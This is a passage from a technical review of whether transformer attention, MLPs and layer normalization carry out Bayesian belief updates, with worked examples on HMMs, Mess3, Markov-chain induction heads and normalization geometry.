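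A finer ablation on the mapping network isolated the effect of attention. One head in the first layer mattered far more than any other, and removing it alone severely disrupted the predictions. In the same layer, the key vectors for different input tokens point in nearly perpendicular directions, which lets a query pick out a particular token. This is good evidence that the network depends on an early lookup step, but it doesn't show what the network does with the tokens it finds.

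### Training without late attention

The experiment on late attention avoids some of these difficulties because the researchers trained a network without attention in its top two layers, rather than removing attention after training, so the other layers could adapt. The top two layers had only MLPs and layer normalization, which process each position separately.

At the training length, its error was 0.00157 bits, which is 21 times the full transformer's error but still very small. Attention in the last two layers is evidently unnecessary to closely approximate the exact predictions. This result fits the view that attention collects the evidence early and position-wise components finish the calculation. But the other seven layers still contain attention, and any of them could perform a multiplication or a division, so the experiment tests only whether attention is needed in the last two.

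At length 50 the error rose to 1.79 bits, more than 60 times that of the full transformer. Agarwal and colleagues infer that late attention is crucial for keeping the belief update stable over long sequences. But losing access to earlier tokens can't by itself explain such a large error, because the MLP-only network, which has no attention, had an error of only about 0.4 bits at this length. Even a network that ignored the observations would probably have done better than the one without late attention.

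The failure may have more to do with unfamiliar positions. As described, the networks use learned position vectors, and training on sequences of 20 observations never adjusts the vectors for later positions, so both transformers received untrained vectors in the second part of each long sequence. The full transformer performed much better with them, but this could be because it is more robust to unfamiliar inputs rather than better at updating beliefs.

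The 1.79-bit error is puzzlingly large. A network that predicts from left to right gives the same answers for the first 20 observations however many follow. If 1.79 bits is the average over all 50 positions, as the definition of the error implies, the last 30 must average about 2.98 bits. But two distributions over five outcomes can differ in entropy by at most 2.32 bits. Either the average covers only some of the positions, or the network gave weight to symbols other than the five possible answers.

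A shortage of layers is not an obvious explanation either. In the construction by Hu and colleagues, which multiplies update matrices in pairs, 20 tokens take five layers and 50 tokens take six. Seven layers with attention would still leave one for reading the header. With five hidden states, the construction needs 56 dimensions and 550 MLP units per layer, well within the widths given for this network. The architecture therefore doesn't rule out such a construction, though gradient descent may not find anything like it.

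### What the MLP-only failure shows

An MLP that receives only the current token will fail on any task in which earlier tokens matter, whether or not the task involves Bayes' rule. The flat error of about 0.4 bits at every position is what one would expect from such a network. The paper is inconsistent about whether the MLP-only networks had access to the earlier tokens. If they did, their failure would be more interesting, because it would suggest that an MLP has trouble learning to combine the tokens.

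Neither failure shows what attention computes. The MLP-only network would fail whether attention multiplies and normalizes beliefs or only moves tokens to where an MLP can use them.

Agarwal and colleagues favor the view that attention mostly moves information, and they describe the mapping network in three stages. The first layer sets up the nearly perpendicular keys. In the middle layers, queries align more and more closely with the keys of the outputs that are still possible. In the last layers, the attention outputs spread out along a smooth curve ordered by entropy. This curve formed between 100,000 and 150,000 training steps. Over the same period, the attention patterns hardly changed, but the predictions became more accurate, mainly near the end of each sequence.

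The timing suggests that the late gains in accuracy came from changes in the vectors that attention carried, not in the attention weights. The value matrices or earlier MLPs could have produced those changes, since both shape these vectors. In the mapping task, entropy is a function of position, so a curve ordered by entropy is also ordered by position and need not represent uncertainty.

A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), places the inference in attention instead. It analyzes a single attention head whose output goes straight to the logits, with no MLP in between, and interprets the attention weights as posterior probabilities over past positions. The two descriptions are compatible if networks with MLPs divide the computation differently from networks without them. In that case, however, the mathematical analysis of training doesn't support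 the claim that MLPs do most of the update, because the model it analyzes has no MLP.

### Later experiments by the same group

In another companion paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested whether a language model uses an entropy direction of this sort. They gave the 24-layer model Pythia-410M prompts with labeled examples such as "happy is positive" and compared its uncertainty with that of a simple Bayesian model. At five layers, they found the direction along which the attention value vectors varied most and removed it from those vectors. The correlation between this direction and Pythia's entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the match with the Bayesian model changed by less than 1 percent. Removing random directions slightly improved the match.

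They conclude that the entropy direction is a "representational trace" of inference, not the part that performs it. The experiment is limited because the correlation was already weak and the residual stream could carry the same information past the attention layers. Still, it is a reason to interpret the entropy probe cautiously, since a component can write a readable estimate of entropy into the residual stream without the rest of the network depending on it.

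No independent group appears to have repeated the HMM experiment. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025), a theoretical paper on what training gradients compute, takes the reported accuracy as given. Agarwal and colleagues list the small scale of the networks, the narrow range of tasks and the restriction to standard transformers as limitations, but not the difficulty of separating attention, normalization and MLPs.

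The closest thing to a further test is *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), by two of the original researchers and a new co-author. It used the same six-layer design on mappings between 16 symbols. Half of the mappings were arbitrary, and the other half were rotations, which add the same number to every input and wrap around at 16. The network had to infer which kind it was given. This removes one weakness of the original mapping task, in which the entropy of the exact prediction depended only on position. Here that entropy is 0.056 bits after three pairs that fit a rotation and 3.70 bits after three that don't.

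With ordinary numbers as tokens, the network's average error was 0.12 bits. Dalal and colleagues then relabeled the symbols at random in every sequence and supplied the key in a header. The error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network with 112 times as many parameters (316 million) only lowered it to 1.17 bits. When the relabeling was the same for all sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits.

The network could read such a header, since a transformer trained only to translate symbols back into numbers reached 100 percent accuracy within 1,500 steps. But when it had to translate a symbol, add a number and give the answer in the relabeled symbols, it reached only 18.6 percent accuracy after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing.

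Like the rotation task, the HMM task requires a network to do arithmetic with information from a header. The outcomes may differ because the HMM header contains the probabilities themselves, which an MLP can multiply once attention has retrieved them, whereas the rotation header contains a code that the network has to apply first. If so, the header's format may affect which components the network uses for the update. Varying the format while keeping the HMMs the same would test this.

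## Attention weights as a posterior over past positions

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that attention mostly retrieves information and that the MLPs do most of the arithmetic. In the attention account, the softmax over past positions does that arithmetic. Its exponential and division perform the multiplication and division in Bayes' rule, and the attention weights are posterior probabilities.

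The attention softmax produces a probability distribution over past positions. Most of the tasks considered so far require a belief state, which is a distribution over hidden states, so this account is mathematically sound but describes the wrong distribution for them.

### From Bayes' rule to the softmax

Suppose exactly one of $n$ past positions holds the information that the current position needs, and call it $J$. Before seeing the query, an observer gives every position the same probability, $1/n$. Let the likelihood of the query, if position $j$ is the right one, be proportional to $e^{s_j}$, where $s_j$ is the query-key score. Bayes' rule then gives

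$$P(J = j \mid q) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_m \tfrac{1}{n}\, e^{s_m}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

The equal priors cancel, leaving the attention softmax. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which total 11.107, so the posterior is 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the values at these positions are 3, 2 and 1, the head outputs their posterior-weighted average, 2.575.

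Attention weights can also account for unequal priors, because a network can add the logarithm of the prior to the score. In Chedid's example, two positions have likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.2 and priors of 0.1 and 0.9. The second position has a posterior probability of 0.818 despite its lower likelihood. A learned preference for nearby positions could act as such a prior.

The derivation works for any scores, because one can always define the likelihood as the exponential of the score, so it can't show that a particular network performs inference. Chedid distinguishes declaring the weights to be probabilities, as earlier work on latent alignment did, from specifying how a position would generate a query and deriving the weights from that. The second approach relies on assumptions that can be wrong.

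### The Gaussian version and the length of the keys

For the generative version, Chedid adapts a construction by Gabbur and colleagues. If position $j$ is the right one, the query is that position's key $k_j$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension. Taken over all positions, this is a mixture of Gaussians centered on the keys. The log-likelihood of the query is

$$\log p(q \mid J = j) = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert k_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{a term that is the same for every } j$$

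Standard attention divides the dot product $q \cdot k_j$ by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The two formulas therefore agree if $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d_k}$ and the middle term is the same for every position, which requires all keys to have the same norm.

If the keys differ in length, attention can favor the wrong position. For example, suppose each key has a single entry, so that $\sigma^2 = 1$, and the keys are 1 and 2 and the query is 1. The query equals the first key, and under equal priors the Gaussian model gives that position a probability of 0.622. But the attention scores are 1 and 2, so the softmax gives it only 0.269.

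Chedid also gives a version for keys of unequal length, in which the prior grows with the length of the key. In this example, the longer key would need a prior probability of 0.818. This version makes the correspondence exact for any set of keys, but only by choosing the prior to cancel the discrepancy. Requiring equal lengths would be more informative, because researchers can check whether a model's keys meet that condition. Layer normalization makes the vectors entering the key matrix more alike in length, but the matrix can still stretch some directions more than others.

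A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights. The output is a posterior mean only if each value vector equals the average information that its position would supply, and the query and values carry no further information that would change those averages or the position probabilities. When both conditions hold, the output is the best estimate of that information under squared error. Small errors in the weights have a limited effect. For example, if the weights misplace 5 percent of the probability and no value vector is longer than 1, the output is off by at most 0.1.

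A good estimate of a vector doesn't guarantee a good prediction, though. Chedid credits Deng and colleagues with stressing that predicting from an average differs from averaging predictions. Suppose the values −1 and 1 are equally probable and a later layer squares its input. The square of the average is 0, but the average of the squares is 1. A transformer averages and then applies its MLP, whereas Bayesian prediction computes a prediction under each hypothesis and then averages.

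The order doesn't matter if each value vector is already a next-token distribution. In another of Chedid's examples, two positions hold the distributions $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, with posterior weights 0.75 and 0.25. Their weighted average, $(0.65, 0.15, 0.20)$, is the correct prediction. An ordinary transformer would still need to take the logarithm of this average before the output softmax.

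### Positions are not hidden states

The best-known Bayesian theory of this kind is not about positions at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, consider a model that receives examples generated by some hidden concept $z$. They prove that a perfectly trained model predicts the next response $r$ by Bayesian model averaging:

$$P(r \mid \text{examples}, c) = \int P(r \mid c, \text{examples}, z)\, P(z \mid \text{examples})\, dz$$

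Here $c$ is the new input, and the posterior is over concepts, which play the same role as the hidden states of an HMM. The result holds for any architecture, so it can't be evidence that attention performs the update. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the result partly explains why recurrent networks without attention can also learn from examples in their input.

To turn attention weights into a belief over hidden states, one would have to assign each position to a state and add up the weights for each state. This fails on Mess3. After a single token 0, the only position has weight 1, so this method gives state 0 a probability of 1 and states 1 and 2 a probability of 0. The correct belief, with the worked example's parameters, is $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$.

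Position weights also combine differently from evidence. Positions are competing hypotheses about where the information is, so the weights of positions in the same group add. Tokens are observations that all occurred, so their likelihoods multiply if they are independent given the hidden state. If each token makes one state four times as probable relative to another, two tokens make it 16 times as probable and three make it 64 times. Adding a second or third position with the same score to a group only doubles or triples the group's original weight relative to the other groups.

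The two distributions coincide if each hypothesis has its own position or group of positions and the scores hold the right quantities. A prompt that lists the candidate answers is one such case. The HMM network that Agarwal and colleagues trained may be another. Its input header has ten tokens for two matrices with five rows each, so each hidden state could have one token for its transitions and another for its emissions. An attention head could then represent the belief as weights on five of those tokens.

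Even there, the softmax would perform only the exponentiation and normalization steps of the update. Its input scores would have to equal the log-probabilities of the states up to a shared constant, so an earlier component would have to accumulate the evidence and account for the hidden state's transitions.

### An average leaves out the amount of evidence

Because attention weights sum to one, a head returns an average. Suppose the value vectors depend only on the tokens. After one token 0 in Mess3, the head returns the value vector for 0, and after two 0s it returns the same vector, whatever the two weights are. The correct belief in state 0 rises from 0.6 to 0.735. (The networks that Piotrowski and colleagues trained avoid this by giving value vectors different lengths at different positions.)

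An example from Chedid shows how much can be lost. One of two hypotheses generates a whole sequence. The first produces A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the second has these reversed. Starting from equal priors, the odds in favor of the first hypothesis are $4^{N_A - N_B}$, where $N_A$ and $N_B$ count the letters. Chedid uses the example to show that the difference $N_A - N_B$ can replace the full sequence, but an average does not preserve that difference:

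| Sequence | Share of A's | Odds for the first hypothesis | Probability that the next letter is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAB | 2/3 | 4 to 1 | 0.680 |
| AABAAB | 2/3 | 16 to 1 | 0.765 |

A head with equal weights returns the same vector for both sequences, so no later component could predict correctly in both cases from that vector alone. Such a component would also need the sequence's length, perhaps from position vectors, and would have to multiply the average by it. Later components can restore the amount lost in averaging in other ways, and Mohammadpour and Franke attribute most of this restoration in their networks to layer normalization.

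A similar gap separates softmax attention from the exact Bayesian formula that Zhang and colleagues derive. In their simplified model, each value is an unknown linear function of features of its key, plus Gaussian noise, and the unknown function has a Gaussian prior. The posterior mean for a query $q$ is

$$V^\top \left(\mathcal{K} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \kappa(q)$$

where $V$ holds the values, $\mathcal{K}$ the similarities between every pair of keys, and $\kappa(q)$ the similarities between the query and each key. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. This formula normalizes with a matrix inverse instead of a softmax, and its weights don't have to sum to one.

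If $n$ examples all have a key identical to the query, their weights under the exact formula sum to $n/(n+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, that is 0.5 after one example, 0.8 after four and 0.99 after 99. The estimate starts near the prior mean of zero and moves toward the observed value as examples accumulate. Softmax weights always sum to one, so after a single example softmax attention returns that example's value without shrinking it toward the prior mean.

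Zhang and colleagues state that the two kinds of attention agree, up to a constant factor, as the number of examples goes to infinity. They assume independent examples, keys and values of length 1, and a Gaussian similarity function. This result gives little information about short sequences, where the amount of evidence matters most.

The agreement also seems to need stronger assumptions. Let the keys be spread evenly around a circle, and let the value at angle $\theta$ be $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)/\sqrt{2}$, which always has length 1. With $\lambda$ fixed, the exact formula converges to the true value at the query. Softmax attention averages in the values of neighboring keys, which shrinks the first two entries to 45 percent of their true size and the last two to 11 percent, so no single constant can correct both.

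A softmax can keep track of the number of matching examples if the network also attends to one fixed position, such as a start-of-sequence token, with a value of zero and a score of $\ln \lambda$. If each of $n$ matching examples has a score of 0, their total weight is $n/(n+\lambda)$, as in the exact formula. In general, attention discards the amount of evidence only if every kind of position it attends to becomes more numerous as the evidence grows. The fixed position prevents this because its term in the softmax denominator stays at $\lambda$ as $n$ increases.

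### Transformers that infer a Markov chain

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy studied trained networks in which both kinds of distribution could appear. They drew $K$ random Markov chains, each with ten visible states, with $K$ ranging from 8 to 1,024, and trained two-layer transformers on sequences from those chains. The input did not identify which chain produced the sequence. The networks had 64-dimensional residual streams, MLPs with 256 units and layer normalization, and read up to 256 tokens.

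A network can predict well here in two ways. It can infer which of the $K$ training chains is generating the sequence by computing a posterior over the chains and using it to average their transition probabilities. Or it can count how often each state has followed the current one, which also works for chains it has never seen. Each strategy has a simpler version that uses only the frequencies of single states. Gibson and colleagues found all four strategies in their networks at different values of $K$ and stages of training.

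To find the responsible components, they replaced the vector passed along one connection at a time with its average over a batch of sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They then removed all the connections that had seemed unimportant and checked that the rest still gave similar predictions. The resulting circuits use attention in different ways:

| Strategy | First attention layer | Second attention layer | How the prediction is formed |
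|---|---|---|---|
| Count single states | nearly equal weights | not needed | the first MLP converts frequencies to logits |
| Infer the chain from single states | nearly equal weights | small role | both MLPs combine the frequencies with the current state |
| Count transitions | previous position | positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current state | the second MLP converts the average to logits |
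| Infer the chain from transitions | previous position | broad average | the second MLP combines the average with the current state |

All the networks first learned to count single states. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to infer the chain, while those trained on more abruptly switched to counting transitions. However, Gibson and colleagues estimate that with fewer than about 7,000 chains, the networks would eventually infer the chain if trained long enough.

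The attention weights of an induction head, the circuit that counts transitions, are the best candidate for a posterior over past positions. The circuit's first attention layer records the previous state at every position. The second compares the current state with these records and attends to the positions where they match. In the idealized limit, each of the $n$ matching positions gets weight $1/n$ and the rest get zero. These weights equal the posterior over source positions if the source's recorded state must match the current state, all positions have equal prior probability, and there is no other evidence.

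But the attention weights are not a posterior over chains. If $m$ of the $n$ matching positions contain a particular state, the head gives that state a probability of $m/n$. Under the distribution the researchers drew the chains from, the Bayesian prediction is $(m+1)/(n+10)$. If state 3 has always followed the current state, for example, the head gives state 3 a probability of 1, while the Bayesian prediction is $(n+1)/(n+10)$.

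| Earlier occurrences | Average from the induction head | Bayesian prediction for state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.182 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.918 |

The head's average leaves out the prior, and the correction needed depends on the number of matches, which averaging discards. Adding a position with ten times the weight of a match and a uniform distribution as its value would give the Bayesian prediction exactly. A head with less sharp attention could partly correct the average without this extra position. If each match has 20 times the weight of each of 100 other positions, a single match receives 17 percent of the attention, while ten matches together receive 67 percent. The second MLP could use this difference to adjust the weight given to the average.

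The circuit that infers the chain from transitions does contain something like a belief state, but in a different place. The first MLP turns each pair of neighboring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$, and the second attention layer averages these vectors:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

The second MLP predicts the next state from $\varphi_n$ and the current state. The pair vectors must be nonlinear functions of the two states, because the average of a linear function would depend only on how often each state occurred, not on which states followed which.

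Gibson and colleagues took the average vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it into the network as it read a sequence from another. The network then predicted using the first chain's transition probabilities. Linear decoding also suggested that, when $K$ was small enough for the network's width, the vector encoded the chain's identity more than the transition counts. The evidence for the simplest form of this circuit is strongest with few chains. With 64 or 128 chains, they had to restore many more connections to recover the network's performance, though inserting the average vector still had the same effect.

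None of this requires the weights to be posterior probabilities. They are spread broadly over the sequence, and the information about the chain is in the vectors they average. Averaging again loses the token count. Suppose each pair vector held the log-probability of that transition under every chain, and one chain had an average advantage of 0.1 nats per token over another. The odds in its favor should be 2.7 to 1 after ten tokens and about 22,000 to 1 after 100, but $\varphi_n$ would be the same in both cases. The network needs another source for the count, at least early in the sequence, before the chain becomes obvious.

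Gibson and colleagues also forced the second attention layer to use equal weights, which makes an induction head impossible. All four strategies still appeared if the residual stream had about 100 dimensions, one for each possible pair of states. So even the networks that generalized to new chains did not need content-dependent attention weights in that layer, provided the MLPs had enough dimensions to use.

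### Posterior weights must change with the evidence

If attention weights are a posterior, they must change by a predictable amount when the evidence changes. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, if new evidence doubles the likelihood of the first position and leaves the others unchanged, the ratio of the first weight to the second must double from 2.72 to 5.44, and the weights become 0.799, 0.147 and 0.054. This is a real test only if the likelihoods come from the process that generated the data, because the weights would automatically match likelihoods calculated from the network's own scores.

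The induction head meets the qualitative part of this requirement, because a different current state moves its weights to different positions. The mapping network that Agarwal and colleagues trained probably does too, since its queries aligned more closely with the remaining outputs in deeper layers. Neither result shows whether the ratios of the weights match independently calculated likelihood ratios, which is a stricter test. Chedid points out that moving weight between two positions with identical value vectors leaves the output unchanged, so even a perfect posterior over those positions might have no effect on the prediction.

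Attention weights that depend only on distance, as they nearly do in the one-layer Mess3 networks, could at most be a prior over positions rather than a posterior. Such a prior would reflect how quickly old tokens lose their relevance in general.

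## Layer normalization as a way to remove the scale of an unnormalized belief

The attention softmax divides by a total over past positions, while layer normalization divides the vector at one position by a number computed from that same vector. This makes layer normalization a more natural candidate for the division in Bayes' rule. In the simplest version of this account, the residual stream carries an unnormalized belief, and layer normalization removes its length and keeps its direction. The direction determines the belief state, because all positive multiples of an unnormalized belief normalize to the same belief state.

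This would explain only the division, not the multiplication by the evidence.

### Centering, then projecting onto a sphere

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, split layer normalization into two geometric steps. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives it a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, writes both steps in one formula, along with the learned gain and bias:

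$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = \sqrt{d}\;\gamma \odot \frac{Pv}{\sqrt{\lVert Pv \rVert^2 + d\,\varepsilon}} + \delta$$

Here $Pv$ is $v$ minus its mean, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, $10^{-5}$ by default, that prevents division by zero. Most vectors end up very near the surface of a sphere. The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the bias shifts it. RMSNorm, which omits the centering, moves each vector along its ray from the origin to the sphere before applying the gain, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes.

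The centering step in layer normalization could lose part of a belief. Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions, one for each state of Mess3. Subtracting the mean from the beliefs $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ and $(0.735, 0.133, 0.133)$ gives two vectors that point in the same direction, so layer normalization turns both into $(1.414, -0.707, -0.707)$. The output still shows which state the belief favors, but not how strongly.

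A wider stream can avoid this, for example by storing each entry twice with opposite signs, so that the mean is always zero. Language models seem to avoid it without any special arrangement. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that the hidden vectors were, on average, already perpendicular to the all-ones vector. This was true of both LayerNorm and RMSNorm models, so the choice between the two probably matters little here.

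### Dividing by the length instead of the sum

Bayes' rule divides by the sum of the entries, whereas layer normalization divides by their Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of their squares. The table compares the two for weighted beliefs from the worked example. It omits the factor $\sqrt{d}$, which the gain can absorb.

| Tokens | Weighted belief | Divided by its sum | Divided by its length |
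|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.200, 0.067, 0.067) | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | (0.905, 0.302, 0.302) |
| 0, 0 | (0.288, 0.052, 0.052) | (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) | (0.969, 0.175, 0.175) |
| a long run of 0s | (0.360, 0.040, 0.040) | (0.818, 0.091, 0.091) | (0.988, 0.110, 0.110) |
| a long run of 0s, then 1 | (0.120, 0.120, 0.040) | (0.429, 0.429, 0.143) | (0.688, 0.688, 0.229) |

The ratios between entries are correct in both columns, but the entries in the last column sum to more than 1. The length depends mostly on the largest entries. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) note in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* that a contribution one tenth the size of the main one increases a sum by 10 percent, but increases the length by only 0.5 percent if it is perpendicular to the main one. The length of a confident belief is therefore close to its largest entry, so dividing by the length brings that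 entry close to 1.

A linear readout can't turn these vectors back into probabilities exactly, because that requires multiplying each one by the length of its belief state, which ranges from 0.577 for the uniform belief to 0.828 after a long run of 0s. A readout that uses the same constant for every vector, treats the three states alike, and always returns numbers that sum to one will be off by about 0.04 for some beliefs.

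An MLP that reads the normalized vector could correct this, but only a linear map and the output softmax follow the final layer normalization. In the worked example, the logit of token 0 should exceed that of token 2 by the difference between the two states' probabilities multiplied by some factor. This factor is 0.64 after one 0 and 0.62 after a long run of 0s, so a linear map can come close with a single value. If the belief has been divided by its length, the factors are 0.42 and 0.51, and no single value fits both well.

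However, a network could make the length almost proportional to the sum. The sum is a linear function of the entries, so an earlier layer can write ten times the sum into an unused direction. That component then dominates the length. For $(0.288, 0.052, 0.052)$, the length becomes 3.931, and dividing the entries by it and multiplying by ten gives $(0.733, 0.132, 0.132)$. At this setting of Mess3, the error is always below 0.003. So layer normalization can approximately divide by the sum if an earlier layer adds this component. This construction doesn't show that training finds such an arrangement.

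### The rest of the residual stream

The divisor depends on everything in the residual stream, including contents other than the belief. Suppose these other contents, such as information about position, are perpendicular to the belief and have length 1. Doubling the unnormalized belief $(0.288, 0.052, 0.052)$ then multiplies the belief part of the output by 1.79, whereas removing the scale completely would leave that part unchanged. If the other contents were much longer than the belief, the divisor would be nearly constant and the belief would keep almost all of its scale.

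A belief that changes length also interferes with everything stored beside it, because normalization rescales the whole stream. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) analyzes this problem for attention layers that read a normalized stream. One part of the stream can determine the attention weights on its own only if the parts are perpendicular and each has a constant length. An unnormalized belief violates the second condition because its length depends on the probability of the sequence.

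Fixed contents can even preserve the information that layer normalization supposedly discards. Shaffy and colleagues study a single attention head that has to count the spaces in a text. With $n$ spaces, the attention output is proportional to $A + nC$, where $A$ comes from a boundary token and $C$ from a space. Layer normalization removes the length of this vector, but its direction still turns from $A$ toward $C$ as $n$ grows. If $A$ and $C$ are perpendicular and $C$ is $\omega$ times as long as $A$, a linear readout can return

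$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{1 + \omega^2 n^2}}$$

With $\omega = 0.01$ and 20 spaces, this is 19.6, which rounds to the right answer. Layer normalization thus removes only the scale that the whole vector shares and preserves the relative sizes of its parts.

The attention softmax divides by a total that is a shared scale of this kind, so the total cancels in their model, which has no residual connection. In an ordinary transformer, the residual connection adds the current token's embedding to the attention output. The embedding has not been divided by the total, so the total cancels only partially.

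### Normalizing the additive estimate

In the one-layer Mess3 networks that Piotrowski and colleagues trained, attention produces the additive estimate, whose entries always sum to one, so layer normalization has no varying scale to remove. If these networks had layer normalization before the MLP, it could still have reduced the overshoot on repeated tokens.

Suppose the stream holds the estimate's departure from the uniform belief, along with other contents of length 1. After a long run of 0s, the additive estimate for state 0 is 0.926, but the exact value is 0.818. Dividing the departure by the length of the whole vector lowers the estimate to 0.813.

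When a 1 follows the run, the same division makes the estimate worse. The additive estimate for state 2 stays at 0.037, which is −0.296 from uniform. But the vector as a whole gets shorter because the tokens conflict, and dividing by a smaller number makes the negative departure larger. The normalized estimate for state 2 falls from 0.094 before the 1 to 0.055 after it, while the exact belief rises from 0.091 to 0.143. If the vector's other contents had a different fixed length, these numbers would change but the direction of the error would not. So in a one-layer network, layer normalization might handle repeated evidence, but the MLP would still have to handle conflicting evidence.

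### A normalized copy that no layer writes back

Transformers usually apply layer normalization before each attention and MLP layer, a placement called pre-norm. Riechers notes that the normalization then acts outside the residual stream, so the stream keeps the unnormalized vector. The network therefore does not seem to renormalize its belief after every token, because no layer stores the normalized belief.

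This makes no difference to reading, because every attention and MLP layer, like the final map to logits, receives the residual stream only after normalization, which removes the raw length. Gupta and colleagues found that normalization reduced the spread of vector lengths by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the model.

Writing an updated belief is harder than reading the current one. In the construction by Hu and colleagues, the MLP adds $(A - I)B$ to turn a stored matrix $B$ into $AB$. If the stored $B$ has length 0.1 but the MLP reads a copy rescaled to length 1, its correction is ten times too large. The network could instead write each new belief into unused directions rather than correct the stored one.

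It could also write the new belief at such a large size that the old one hardly matters. Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, prove that gradient descent finds this solution in a related problem. The power method finds a matrix's leading direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and dividing by the length. Their network applies the same attention layer several times, without softmax or MLPs, and each pass changes the vector $a$ to

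$$a' = \frac{a + \rho M a}{\lVert a + \rho M a \rVert}$$

where $M$ is a matrix computed from the input and $\rho$ is learned. The residual connection supplies the unwanted old $a$. During training, $\rho$ grows without limit, so $Ma$ increasingly outweighs $a$, and the division removes the excess size. Without normalization, the layer can't learn the step exactly even when it trains on the correct answer for every single step, because some of the old vector always remains at any $\rho$ that gives an output of reasonable size.

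A Mess3 belief follows the same procedure during a run of 0s, but with a different divisor. Each new 0 multiplies the belief by $T^{(0)}$, and the belief approaches the direction $(9, 1, 1)$, which $T^{(0)}$ scales by 0.44. The next largest eigenvalue of $T^{(0)}$ is 0.15, so each further 0 eventually shrinks the remaining gap to about a third of its size.

The proof doesn't extend to belief updating in general, where the matrix changes with every token. Wu and colleagues also normalize after the residual addition, so their network writes the normalized vector back to the residual stream. In a pre-norm network, each layer would have to write a larger vector than the layer before. The lengths Gupta and colleagues measured grow with depth, but lengths would probably grow in any stream that accumulates the outputs of many layers.

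### Beliefs too small to normalize

An unnormalized Mess3 belief shrinks with each token. Its entries sum to 0.00017 after ten 0s and to about 0.000007 after ten tokens of the repeating cycle 0, 1, 2. At that size, the small constant $\varepsilon$ makes up most of the divisor in layer normalization.

In Riechers's formula, the constant $\varepsilon$ contributes more to the divisor than the vector does once the vector's length falls below $\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}$. For 64 dimensions and the default $\varepsilon$, this is 0.025. A belief stored at its natural size, with nothing else in the residual stream, would fall below this length at the third or fourth token. Well below it, the divisor is practically constant, so layer normalization multiplies every vector by about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or 316, and removes practically none of the differences in scale.

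A network can avoid this with little extra computation by multiplying the belief by a constant at each token. With a factor of 3, the sums after ten tokens are about 10 for the run of 0s and 0.43 for the cycle, both far above the point where $\varepsilon$ matters. The sums still differ, so the normalization would still have to remove the difference in scale, and any fixed contents in the stream would have to be small compared with the shorter of the two vectors.

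### Probing before and after the final normalization

Shai and colleagues fitted their linear probe for the belief on both sides of the final layer normalization in their four-layer Mess3 network. The mean squared error was 0.0004 before normalization and 0.0003 after, and the two fractals looked much the same.

If the final normalization performed the missing division, the probe should have done far worse before it than after it. At that network's setting, the unnormalized belief is over 100,000 times larger after ten identical tokens than after ten tokens of the repeating cycle. A linear map can't undo such differences, so something close to the normalized belief must already have been in the stream. This rules out the simplest version of the account for this normalization and this network.

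The small improvement is weak evidence that the final normalization helps, because the two errors are rounded to one digit and could be nearly equal or differ by almost half. The fact that normalization did not increase the error is more informative. If the belief is linear in the stream, dividing by the stream's length distorts the belief by about the same percentage as the length varies between inputs. An error of 0.0003 allows a distortion of only a few percent, so either the length hardly varied or the probe used some of its 64 inputs to compensate.

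Normalization often makes little difference to a linear probe. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compares probes on the raw stream and its normalized copy that recover which words in a sentence depend on each other. The best scores were 0.7755 on the raw stream and 0.7741 on the normalized copy, and scores differed clearly only in the deepest layers, where the stream's length grew sharply. We should therefore expect similar scores whenever the lengths at a given depth are fairly uniform.

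The result also doesn't apply to every trained network, since Mohammadpour and Franke found one in which the final normalization does change the posterior. In the usual pre-norm arrangement, the network that Shai and colleagues trained would have eight earlier normalizations, two in each block. Any of them could have contributed to the division before the probe's first measurement of the stream.

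## Transformers that infer a common cause: normalization restores the count of evidence

The final layer normalization barely changes the belief in the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues probed, but it changes the belief considerably in the networks that Mohammadpour and Franke trained. Just after attention, the part of the residual stream that represents evidence has the same strength after one piece of evidence as after two that agree, yet the final prediction is correctly more confident after two. Mohammadpour and Franke trace most of the increase in confidence to the length of the residual stream vector. The second piece of evidence makes the vector shorter, so normalization divides it by a smaller number.

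### One cause and two effects

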